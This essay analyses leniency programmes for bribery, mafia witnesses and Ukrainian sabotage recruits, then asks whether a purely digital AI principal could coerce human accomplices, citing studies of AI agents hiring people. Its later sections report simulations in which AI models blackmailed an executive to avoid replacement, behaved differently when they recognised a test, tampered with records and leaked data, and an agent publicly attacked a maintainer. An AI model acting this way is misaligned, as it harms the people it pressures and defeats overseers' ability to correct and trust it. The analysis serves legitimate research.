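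India has adopted only a narrow version of the idea. A 2018 amendment to its anti-corruption law made it an offence to pay a bribe unless an official compels the payment and the payer reports it within seven days.

### China's 1997 reform

In 1997 China legalised the payment of harassment bribes, as Basu later proposed. But Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Corruption and Asymmetric Sanctions* that the same reform made it easier for officials to get lighter sentences by cooperating with prosecutors, if the bribes were small enough. Basu wanted heavier punishment for officials. Some observers nonetheless thought that China had already tried his proposal and found that it didn't work.

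In their model, a citizen repeatedly needs the same office. If a report sends the official to prison, the citizen deals with a successor next time. But if the official gets a light penalty and keeps his job, he can refuse the citizen's next application, so the citizen may pay and say nothing. Leniency for the citizen alone can discourage harassment bribes, but adding leniency for the official can make them easier to sustain.

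Corruption convictions fell by about 30% around the time of the reform. This is hard to interpret because either less corruption or less detection could cause it. Convictions fell immediately, although one might expect a reform that encouraged reporting to raise them at first, as old bribes came to light, before lowering them.

Perrotta Berlin and colleagues collected a random sample of 171 court cases from 1986 to 2010, with 255 defendants. Harassment bribes made up 12.5% of the cases before the reform and 8.8% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the average bribe, adjusted for inflation, rose from about 486,000 yuan to 1.3 million, and officials accused of selling illegal favours held higher ranks. They conclude that the likeliest explanation is that the authorities had become more tolerant of small bribes.

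In an earlier paper, Perrotta Berlin, Spagnolo and Qin put more of the blame on leniency, arguing that it probably helped officials retaliate and so discouraged reports. *Asymmetric Sanctions and Corruption* (Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2026), the version published in March 2026, still warns that leniency for both sides can backfire, but suggests that the reform may have reflected greater tolerance of small bribes. If the authorities simply stopped pursuing these cases, the fall in convictions is little evidence of how leniency affects reporting. China is therefore a poor test of Basu's proposal and only weak evidence for the danger of retaliation.

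### Mafia witnesses in Italy

The Sicilian mafioso Tommaso Buscetta began to testify for the state years before Italy had a general system for rewarding such witnesses. His evidence was central to a trial in Palermo that ended in 1987 with the conviction of 360 of the 474 defendants. Few others followed him until 1991, when a new law offered lighter sentences to mafia members who helped prosecutors. More than a thousand have cooperated since then.

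Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2013), in *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime*, compared mafia crime before and after the law, concentrating on murders because the police learn of nearly all of them. Mafia murders had been increasing and reached 719 in 1991, about half as many as all other intentional murders. By 2007 there were 119, about a fifth as many as the others. Mafia murders rose and fell in the same way in four provinces with different mafias, so the end of a single gang war probably doesn't explain the fall. Robberies of banks and post offices, which the mafias usually had little to do with, increased during the 1990s.

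After the law, the number of cases prosecutors brought per reported offence of mafia membership also rose, to about two. It had previously been lower than the equivalent figure for membership of ordinary criminal groups, which stayed around one. The comparison is useful because only mafia members could earn the lighter sentences.

But the 1991 law also increased punishments for mafia members who didn't cooperate, and Italy introduced witness protection in the same year. In 1992 the Sicilian mafia murdered the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, and the government responded by sending soldiers to Sicily and tightening prison conditions for mafiosi. Any of these changes could have reduced murders or increased prosecutions. Acconcia and colleagues couldn't test for a sudden change in prosecutions in 1991 because they had no provincial figures from before 1993.

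They also found that in the ten judicial districts where the mafias were strongest, fewer members cooperated when courts acquitted a larger share of defendants. This makes sense if members compare the reward for talking with their chance of going free. For example, a defendant might lose 100 if convicted and have a 50% chance of acquittal, so his expected loss from staying silent is 50. If he talks, he gets a lighter sentence, which he counts as a loss of 20, but he also fears revenge, which adds an expected loss of 40. The total is 60, so he stays silent. If the chance of acquittal fell to 20%, his expected loss from silence would rise to 80, and he would talk.

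At the end of 2008, only 95 of the 833 participants in the protection programme were former members of the 'Ndrangheta, while the Sicilian mafia and the Camorra each accounted for roughly a third. Acconcia and colleagues attribute this to the 'Ndrangheta's blood ties. A man who would have to testify against his brothers probably needs a much better offer. The comparison would be more convincing, though, if it adjusted for the number of members in each mafia. Several famous bosses also refused to cooperate despite life sentences. Members seldom came forward before they were under investigation, so the law seems to have worked mainly on people who already had reason to fear prison.

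Leniency can also help a boss by making recruits cheaper. Suppose a recruit has a 30% chance of conviction and would lose 100 if convicted. He will want at least 30 in extra pay. If he can reduce the loss to 20 by informing on the boss, he will settle for 6. The boss saves 24 but risks being informed on. That risk is very small if recruits know nothing that would help convict the boss.

In *Optimal Leniency and the Organization Design of Group Delinquency*, Immordino, Piccolo and Roberti (2018) add that criminals can change how they organise in response to an amnesty. In their model, when subordinates know a lot about the boss, the state does best to offer a large amnesty aimed at hierarchies, even though more criminals then work as equal partners. When subordinates know little, the state does better with a smaller amnesty, which breaks up the partnerships but leaves many hierarchies in place.

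### Recruits who report before acting

Article 111 of Ukraine's Criminal Code, which covers treason, exempts a citizen who has accepted a criminal assignment from a foreign state if he has done nothing to carry it out and voluntarily tells the authorities about the contact and the assignment. Parliament kept this exemption when it increased the wartime penalties for treason in 2022. Someone who agreed to burn a van but changed his mind before acting can therefore report his handler, for instance through the SSU's chatbot, without facing a treason charge.

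The exemption makes a handler's threats much weaker before the first crime. If the handler says that agreeing to help has already made the recruit a traitor, the recruit can still go to the police and lose nothing, provided he knows and trusts the rule. But he loses this protection as soon as he acts. A handler who understands this has a reason to ask for something small first, such as a photograph of a building. Many recruits begin with simple tasks, although handlers may only be testing their reliability.

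The 14-year-old in Odesa who wanted to stop after burning a soldier's car had already done too much to qualify for the exemption. A voluntary confession can reduce a sentence under Ukrainian law, but the court decides by how much, so he would have had to weigh a threat he understood against an uncertain reduction.

Extending leniency to a first minor offence would do little to help recruits enforce payment from a handler in Russia, because he has little to fear from a teenager's report to the SSU. The problem that Buccirossi and Spagnolo describe could arise if the exemption covered people who had already acted and the police could reach the person who hired them. A recruit who hadn't been paid for an arson could then threaten to report whoever hired him, which would make promises of payment more believable and recruitment easier. An exemption that ends with the first act can't have this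 effect.

The stronger objection is that teenagers might think they can commit one arson without consequences. The state could reduce this risk by requiring them to come forward before anyone had identified them and to compensate the victim. It would also get less information in return for leniency than Italian prosecutors get from a mafioso, because the recruit may know only his handler's username. But he might still be able to warn the police about the next target or identify the account that paid him.

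### What makes an offer work

In Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model, a government can avoid helping criminals enforce their deals in two ways. It can keep the penalty for reporting above the expected penalty for silence, or it can offer a reward so large that nobody can trust a partner to keep quiet. The first gives people in long partnerships less reason to report. Many people dislike the second because it pays offenders. Most real programmes fall between the two, including the American and European cartel programmes, which at most cancel the fine.

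It also matters who qualifies for leniency. In an earlier version of the price-fixing experiment, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, found that excluding ringleaders, though it seems fair, raised prices without deterring any more cartels. Partners may have found a ringleader easier to trust when he could gain nothing by reporting them. With bribes, it makes sense to favour the citizen over the official, who has the power to retaliate. Some economists would also require the payer to report the bribe himself, so that he can't pay, say nothing and claim immunity if the police find out.

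An offender also has to know what will happen to him if he reports. FREE Policy Brief's *Expanding Leniency to Fight Collusion and Corruption* (2016) describes companies that both fix prices for public contracts and bribe the officials who award them. Someone who reports the price-fixing may get immunity for it but still be prosecuted for the bribes. Suppose he expects to lose 20 by keeping quiet, while reporting the cartel carries a 50% chance of a bribery conviction, which would mean losing 150. He keeps quiet, because he would lose 75 on average by reporting. His partners can also threaten to reveal the bribery if he leaves, so the lack of leniency for bribery can hold the cartel together. The policy brief recommends letting people report all their crimes to one authority and get leniency for all of them, under rules that don't depend on a prosecutor's discretion.

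Certainty has a drawback when the offer of leniency is only moderate. A businessman who knows that he will pay exactly 10 can threaten an official more convincingly than one who might pay anything from nothing to 100. Clear rules are therefore most useful when the offer is generous enough to break the deal.

The right protection depends on who might retaliate. Someone who testifies against a mafia, and his family, may need new identities and a home far away. A citizen who reports a bribe may only need a different official to handle his next application. In China, removing the official from his post would have helped such a citizen more than a promise of immunity.

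Generous offers of leniency also attract liars. In 1985 an Italian court sentenced Enzo Tortora, a popular television presenter, to ten years in prison after members of the Camorra falsely accused him of drug trafficking. An appeal court cleared him the following year. An accomplice can describe a crime in convincing detail and add an innocent person to the story, so the accuracy of the rest doesn't prove that everyone he names was involved. Courts can ask for independent evidence against each person he names, and prosecutors can withdraw the benefits if he has lied.

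Independent evidence helps less when the crime is real but the person reporting it set it up. In the earlier example, a businessman who could get a reward of 150 would make 70 by paying an official 80 and reporting him straight away. Capping the reward would remove this temptation, but a cap below 140 could also make the businessman's promise of silence believable again. It may be better to pay the full reward only to people who can show that the other side proposed the deal.

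## Which of these bonds could a purely digital principal create?

The 14-year-old in Odesa who burned a soldier's car had been looking for easy money on Telegram, and the people who later threatened him were in Russia. To him, they were close to being a purely digital principal, one that acts only through messages, records and payments and has no physical presence. But they were people, with colleagues who could travel and a state that supported them. Software working alone would have neither, and some of the bonds described so far depend on that kind of support much more than others do.

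### The case that it could create many of them

A principal who threatens to expose a recruit needs evidence and a way to contact both the recruit and whoever would punish him. The principal can do all of this by message, as human handlers already do. The fake security officers in Ukraine got teenagers to burn vehicles without meeting them, and a program that can hold a convincing conversation could presumably do the same.

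Software might also make some holds worth obtaining that weren't before. In an earlier example, a hold made a recruit 20 percentage points less likely to go to the police. Replacing a recruit who talked cost €500, so the hold saved the principal €100 on average, which might not have justified a handler's effort. If a program could obtain the hold for €1, it would be well worth obtaining. But if software could also find a replacement for €4, the hold would save only 80 cents, less than it cost.

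Ordinary work for a remote employer can produce compromising evidence without anyone asking for a secret. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI systems can hire people for physical tasks, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks visible on 31 May 2026, all but one on that site. Of these tasks, 37% required photographs, 31% required evidence of the worker's identity, and 24% required workers to use their own online accounts. About 19% involved repeated checks. If one of these tasks turned out to be illegal, whoever posted it might already have the worker's name and a picture of the result.

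Tasks from posters labelled as AI agents or bots were more likely to involve physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75%, compared with 55% for posters labelled human). But there were only 72 such tasks, posted under 20 names, and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data. The study covers what posters asked for, not what workers sent, and more than half of the tasks had already been cancelled. It gives no evidence that anyone used the material as a threat.

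For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 tasks from the same marketplace on 20 February 2026, soon after it opened. Of these, 99 came through software channels rather than the web page. People can use these channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI system was acting alone, but some accounts posted faster than a person comfortably could. One published 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds. The site labelled the poster as "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through software, so a worker would have had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI system had hired him.

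The two researchers sorted about 35 of the tasks into six kinds of abuse, such as opening online accounts in bulk or impersonating someone in job interviews. (They count 51 abusive tasks when testing screening rules, and don't explain the difference.) None of the cases they describe involved a hold over the worker. The posters offered money, typically $25 per worker. Half of the tasks attracted at least 29 applications, and an employer with that many applicants has little need to blackmail any of them.

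Some posters may not have meant to pay either. One of the researchers applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is common, because 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed had no record of anyone being hired. So far the marketplace seems to rely much more on pay and easy replacement than on trust or coercion.

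### What software would need people for

Software can't lock a gate, keep a passport in a safe or hold a child. It could pay somebody to do these things, but would then have to rely on that person. Suppose a program pays a guard $50 a day to hold a worker whose family would give $3,000 to get him back. The guard can make two months' pay by selling the worker back to his family and disappearing. A human boss could go after the guard. The program would have to hire someone else to do it, and that person might betray it too.

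A recruit can easily send a copy of his passport, and the copy makes a denunciation more convincing because it identifies him. But he still has the original and can leave the country with it.

Anyone can put a relative's name and address in a message, but the recruit also has to believe somebody will go there. Howard, one of the drug couriers in Ecuador, believed an unspoken threat partly because his contact had a pistol. A program has nothing comparable to show, but it might not need to if the recruit assumes he is dealing with a gang.

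A program can keep accounts, add charges and hold back wages. In Cambodia, however, workers who supposedly owed thousands of dollars ran away as soon as their guards fled. Unpaid wages may work better than debt at a distance, since someone who is owed $200 might do one more job in the hope of collecting it, though this becomes less likely each time the money fails to arrive.

A program, like a person, would struggle to prove that it had deleted a file. PowerSchool, whose software keeps student records for many American schools, paid a hacker to delete data stolen in a December 2024 breach. The breach exposed personal information about millions of students and teachers, according to *PowerSchool Paid a Hacker’s Ransom. Now Cyber Criminals Are Threatening Schools* (Langreo and Prothero, 2025). The company told its customers that it had observed the deletion and believed the data was gone, according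 to *PowerSchool paid a hacker’s extortion demand* (Dissent, 2025). By May 2025, someone was using the data to extort school districts.

A program can copy itself as well as the file, and a promise from one copy may not bind the others. For the burglar in the example, denunciation adds an expected loss of 80. If he confesses to one copy, and there is a 5% chance that it will expose him even though he has been loyal, his expected loss from confessing is 4. If five copies have the confession and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing him, the chance that at least one does is about 23%, and his expected loss rises to 18. If he expects to gain 10 from the job, he would confess to one copy but not to five, and he has no way to find out how many there are.

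| Device | What works remotely | What needs human hands | What ends the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared crime | Proposing it, keeping a record and reporting it | Committing any physical part of it, and arresting the recruit | The police solve it anyway, or the recruit gets leniency |
| Secrets | Receiving, storing and disclosing them | Only the punishment, which others carry out | Exposure or confession, but not a promise to delete |
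| Debt | Recording it, adding charges and withholding pay | Collecting by force or stopping the debtor from leaving | Payment, if the principal honours it, or the discovery that nobody can collect |
| Documents | Keeping copies | Keeping the originals | A replacement passport ends the hold of an original, but nobody can recall a copy |
| Relatives | Naming them in a threat | Seizing, watching or harming them | Police protection, a move to a safe place, or disbelief |
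| Mutual exchange | Swapping evidence or depositing money | A person or company that would suffer if the principal cheated | The principal abandons what it pledged, or either side's secret comes out |

Secrets and shared crimes travel best, though only against a recruit whom the police or his family would punish.

### A principal that nobody can punish

Schelling advises the eavesdropper to insist on evidence against the murderer too, but this is hard to apply to a program. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal analysis based mainly on English law, Krook (2026) explains that courts treat an AI system as property, which has no legal personality and can't have the guilty mind that most crimes require. A recruit could therefore have every message the program sent him and still be unable to get it convicted.

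Changing the law so that a digital principal could be convicted might not help much. Krook points out that if the authorities ban one account, the user can open another, and if they shut down the whole model, they also punish the copies that did nothing wrong. Even then, a copy elsewhere may carry on. The loss from denunciation, L in the formula for a bond, is then close to zero.

Money might be a partial substitute. Suppose a program deposits $500 with a third party, who will return it only if the recruit receives the $400 he was promised. A principal that cheated him would save $400 but lose $500, whether it was a person or a program with a budget. RentAHuman uses a related arrangement, escrow, in which an intermediary holds the payment until the work is done. But the intermediary has to judge whether the job was done. A lawful company that found out the job was a crime should freeze the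 money and call the police, while an unlawful one might keep the money for itself.

Krook also discusses a proposal to group a user's AI agents into a kind of corporation, which could own money and pay fines. A recruit could then threaten something that mattered to the group. But criminals would have good reason not to register their agents.

A recruit has more to bargain with if a person is using the AI system as a tool, because his evidence might lead to that person. The evidence could also get the system's account closed before a plan is complete. That threat is strong while the principal still needs something, but it may not help the recruit get paid, because pay usually comes after the work, when there may be nothing left to stop.

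A principal can take a hostage without giving one, but careful recruits may stay away, as many hawks did in the Bologna experiment when only their partner could impose a penalty. A digital principal would probably have to pay more, or find people who didn't notice that the arrangement was one-sided.

### When the worker doesn't know

It could also hire people who do not know they are taking part in a crime. English law calls such a person an innocent agent. In an old case that Krook describes, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child, who died. The man was guilty of murder, but his wife was not.

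Krook considers five situations in which an AI system hires people and a crime results, including one where the system breaks the law without its user's knowledge and one where nobody can identify the user. For each, Krook asks whether the user, the AI system, the developer and the hired worker would be liable. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, for a user who deliberately orders a crime. Ten depend on what the party knew or intended, or on negligence, and the other nine are no.

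These figures describe hypothetical cases, so they can't show how often crimes would go unpunished. Five of the nine are the AI system itself, which can't be liable in any of the five situations. The worker's position, which is more informative, depends in every situation on whether he knew the essential facts, although deliberately not asking may count as knowledge.

A worker who doesn't know he is helping with a crime is useful to a principal but hard to blackmail, because he has committed no offence. The principal can try to trap him by telling him what he has done, as a money mule's recruiter might, but the worker may then go to the police. The message is also evidence that he hadn't known before.

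One of Krook's proposals could make such workers easier to threaten. It would hold hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove a guilty mind. This would give people a reason to ask questions before they accept a strange job. But a worker who failed to ask would be guilty from the start, and the principal could truthfully tell him so. Exempting workers who report promptly once they learn the job's purpose would remove most of this threat.

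### Blackmail in simulations

Laboratory tests have shown that AI systems can recognise a secret as a means of pressure. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put 16 models from several developers in charge of an invented firm's email. In the main test, each model was told to promote American interests. It then read that the firm was changing direction, that an executive would replace the model that afternoon with a system that shared the new aims, and that the same executive was having an affair.

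Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, GPT-4o in 15% and Llama 4 Maverick in none. The models did not attempt blackmail when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals.

Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the models no good alternative to blackmail. In the emails, colleagues appeared to have already failed to change the executive's mind, and nobody above him appeared to be reachable. The rates therefore apply to cases where blackmail looked like the only way to succeed, and they would probably have been lower if the models had had an easier alternative. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

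Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in that test. This result is less reassuring for Haiku 4.5 than for later models, which were not trained on scenarios much like the test. The longer version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), explains that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and reports that this training can lower the blackmail rate without improving behaviour in other situations.

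A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison from the technical report on Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to publish full results from these scenarios because the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and the company didn't trust its behaviour to be representative. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out catastrophic autonomous action by Claude.

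Lynch and colleagues looked for other kinds of misconduct in simulations with newer models. In the case closest to managing a person, Claude Opus 4.5 acted as an office assistant that believed its company was publishing a false safety result. After the simulated company blocked its messages to outsiders, the assistant turned to a nervous junior employee. It gave her evidence, explained what a human could do that it couldn't, and helped her word a public question. It also told her several times that it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. It influenced her through persuasion and support and had no hold over her.

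In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped its user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. This is closer to how a human criminal might use such a system, because the user wanted the blackmail.

These tests don't show whether an AI system could control real accomplices. The executive was a target who had never agreed to do anything for the model. Anthropic counted blackmail attempts, so the rates don't show how often a real person would give in. Managing an accomplice would mean dealing for weeks with someone who might refuse, lie, ask for more money or show the messages to a friend. The tests also suggest that threatening to have an AI system shut down could be a risky way for recruits to control it, because several models responded to the threat of replacement with blackmail.

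At least one AI agent has attempted coercion outside the laboratory. In February 2026, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, after he rejected code it had written. Lynch and colleagues describe the attack as an attempt to change his mind. It was a poor way to gain a hold over him, because once the agent had published the attack, it could no longer threaten to do so.

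### Would fabricated evidence make threats stronger?

A digital principal that has no real secret to hold over a recruit could invent one. The recruit would not have to confess or commit a crime first, and an innocent person might be as frightened of a forged video as a guilty person is of a real one. AI systems will sometimes falsify records, at least in simulations. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a user at a fictional company wanted to hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

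The opposite view is that once forgeries are common, people can deny everything. The threat to reveal the old burglary added an expected loss of 80 when the evidence gave a 90% chance of punishment. If that evidence is a video, and courts become so wary of videos that the chance falls to 35%, the threat adds only 25. That is less than the 30 the burglar could gain by running off with the loot.

Both effects could occur together, because the audiences differ. A court can ask for the original recording and other evidence, as Ukrainian investigators did with Melnychenko's recordings of the president. A parent or employer may react before anyone has checked. Forgery is therefore likely to be more useful for threatening people with shame than with prison. Real crimes also leave payments, witnesses and burned vans, which are harder to explain away than a video.

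Forgery is also a poor way to secure lasting obedience. A recruit has less reason to obey if the principal can forge evidence of another crime whenever it likes, because obeying may not prevent the next threat. A forgery may still work once against someone who panics.

### Would recruits fear an AI's report to the police?

If a tip contains facts the police can check, they don't need to trust, or even identify, its sender. The threat may also be easier for a program to carry out than for a human accomplice. Unlike O'Keefe, a program can't be sent to prison, and unlike King Stephen, it need not feel pity. Its operator could set it to report every betrayal, like a dead man's switch.

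However, reporting a recruit may also lead investigators to the program's account and to everyone else who works for it. A program with one recruit might accept that risk, but one with fifty would have a lot to lose by punishing one of them.

The recruit must also believe that the program will leave him alone if he is loyal. Lynch and colleagues' simulations suggest this could be a serious weakness. In the scenario with the hidden payment, GPT-5.5 helped the user in some runs, but in others it went against his wishes and warned his lawyer or investors. If a program would report 40% of recruits who cheat it but also 30% of those who don't, its threat to reveal the burglary adds only 0.1 × 80, or 8, to what a recruit stands to lose by cheating.

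In the scenario about the false safety result, the models sent confidential information outside the company without permission in only nine of 260 runs. The scenarios involved exposing an employer's misconduct, not punishing an accomplice, so the rates can't be applied to partnerships between criminals. They do show how hard it would be for a recruit to predict what a particular model will do.

Many recruits may never face the question, because they will think they are dealing with a person. To test whether it matters to those who know otherwise, researchers could repeat the venture game and tell some players that their partner is a program able to impose the penalty. If those players shared as often as the rest, a threat from software would seem to be about as effective as one from a stranger.

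### Would the authorities favour a recruit who exposes an AI principal?

They have good reasons to do so. A program can't compete with the recruit for leniency, so he may be the only witness. Krook suggests that the recruit's messages could contain the only surviving clue to what the user or developer did, for example if the system told him which instructions came from its user and which it had come up with itself.

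Krook also gives a reason to expect the reverse. When nobody can find the user, the recruit is the only identifiable human in the case, and the police may feel strong pressure to hold somebody responsible. If the recruit's evidence leads only to an abandoned account, a prosecutor who wants a conviction may settle for convicting the recruit.

The terms of the offer could therefore matter more than its size. Suppose a recruit would lose 100 if convicted and has a 40% chance of being caught if he stays silent. Talking ensures his own conviction, but a prosecutor offers to reduce the loss to 20 if his evidence convicts someone above him. With an AI principal, he may think there is only a 10% chance of such a conviction. He would expect to lose 92 by talking and 40 by staying silent, so he stays silent. If he gets the same reduction for telling everything he knows, whether or not it leads to another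 conviction, he expects to lose 20 by talking, so he talks.

He might also have to hurry, because the police could obtain the program's records themselves. Krook notes that courts can order companies to preserve records of conversations with their AI systems. In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's terms, a program that deals separately with each recruit is a hierarchy in which one member knows everything. In the earlier group of ten, a well-hidden boss kept each subordinate's risk of arrest to about 6%. If the police have a 10% chance of obtaining the program's records, that risk rises to about 14%, which is higher than if the recruits had shared their secrets in pairs. Once the police have the records, the program loses its hold over all of its recruits, and they have little left to offer in return for leniency.
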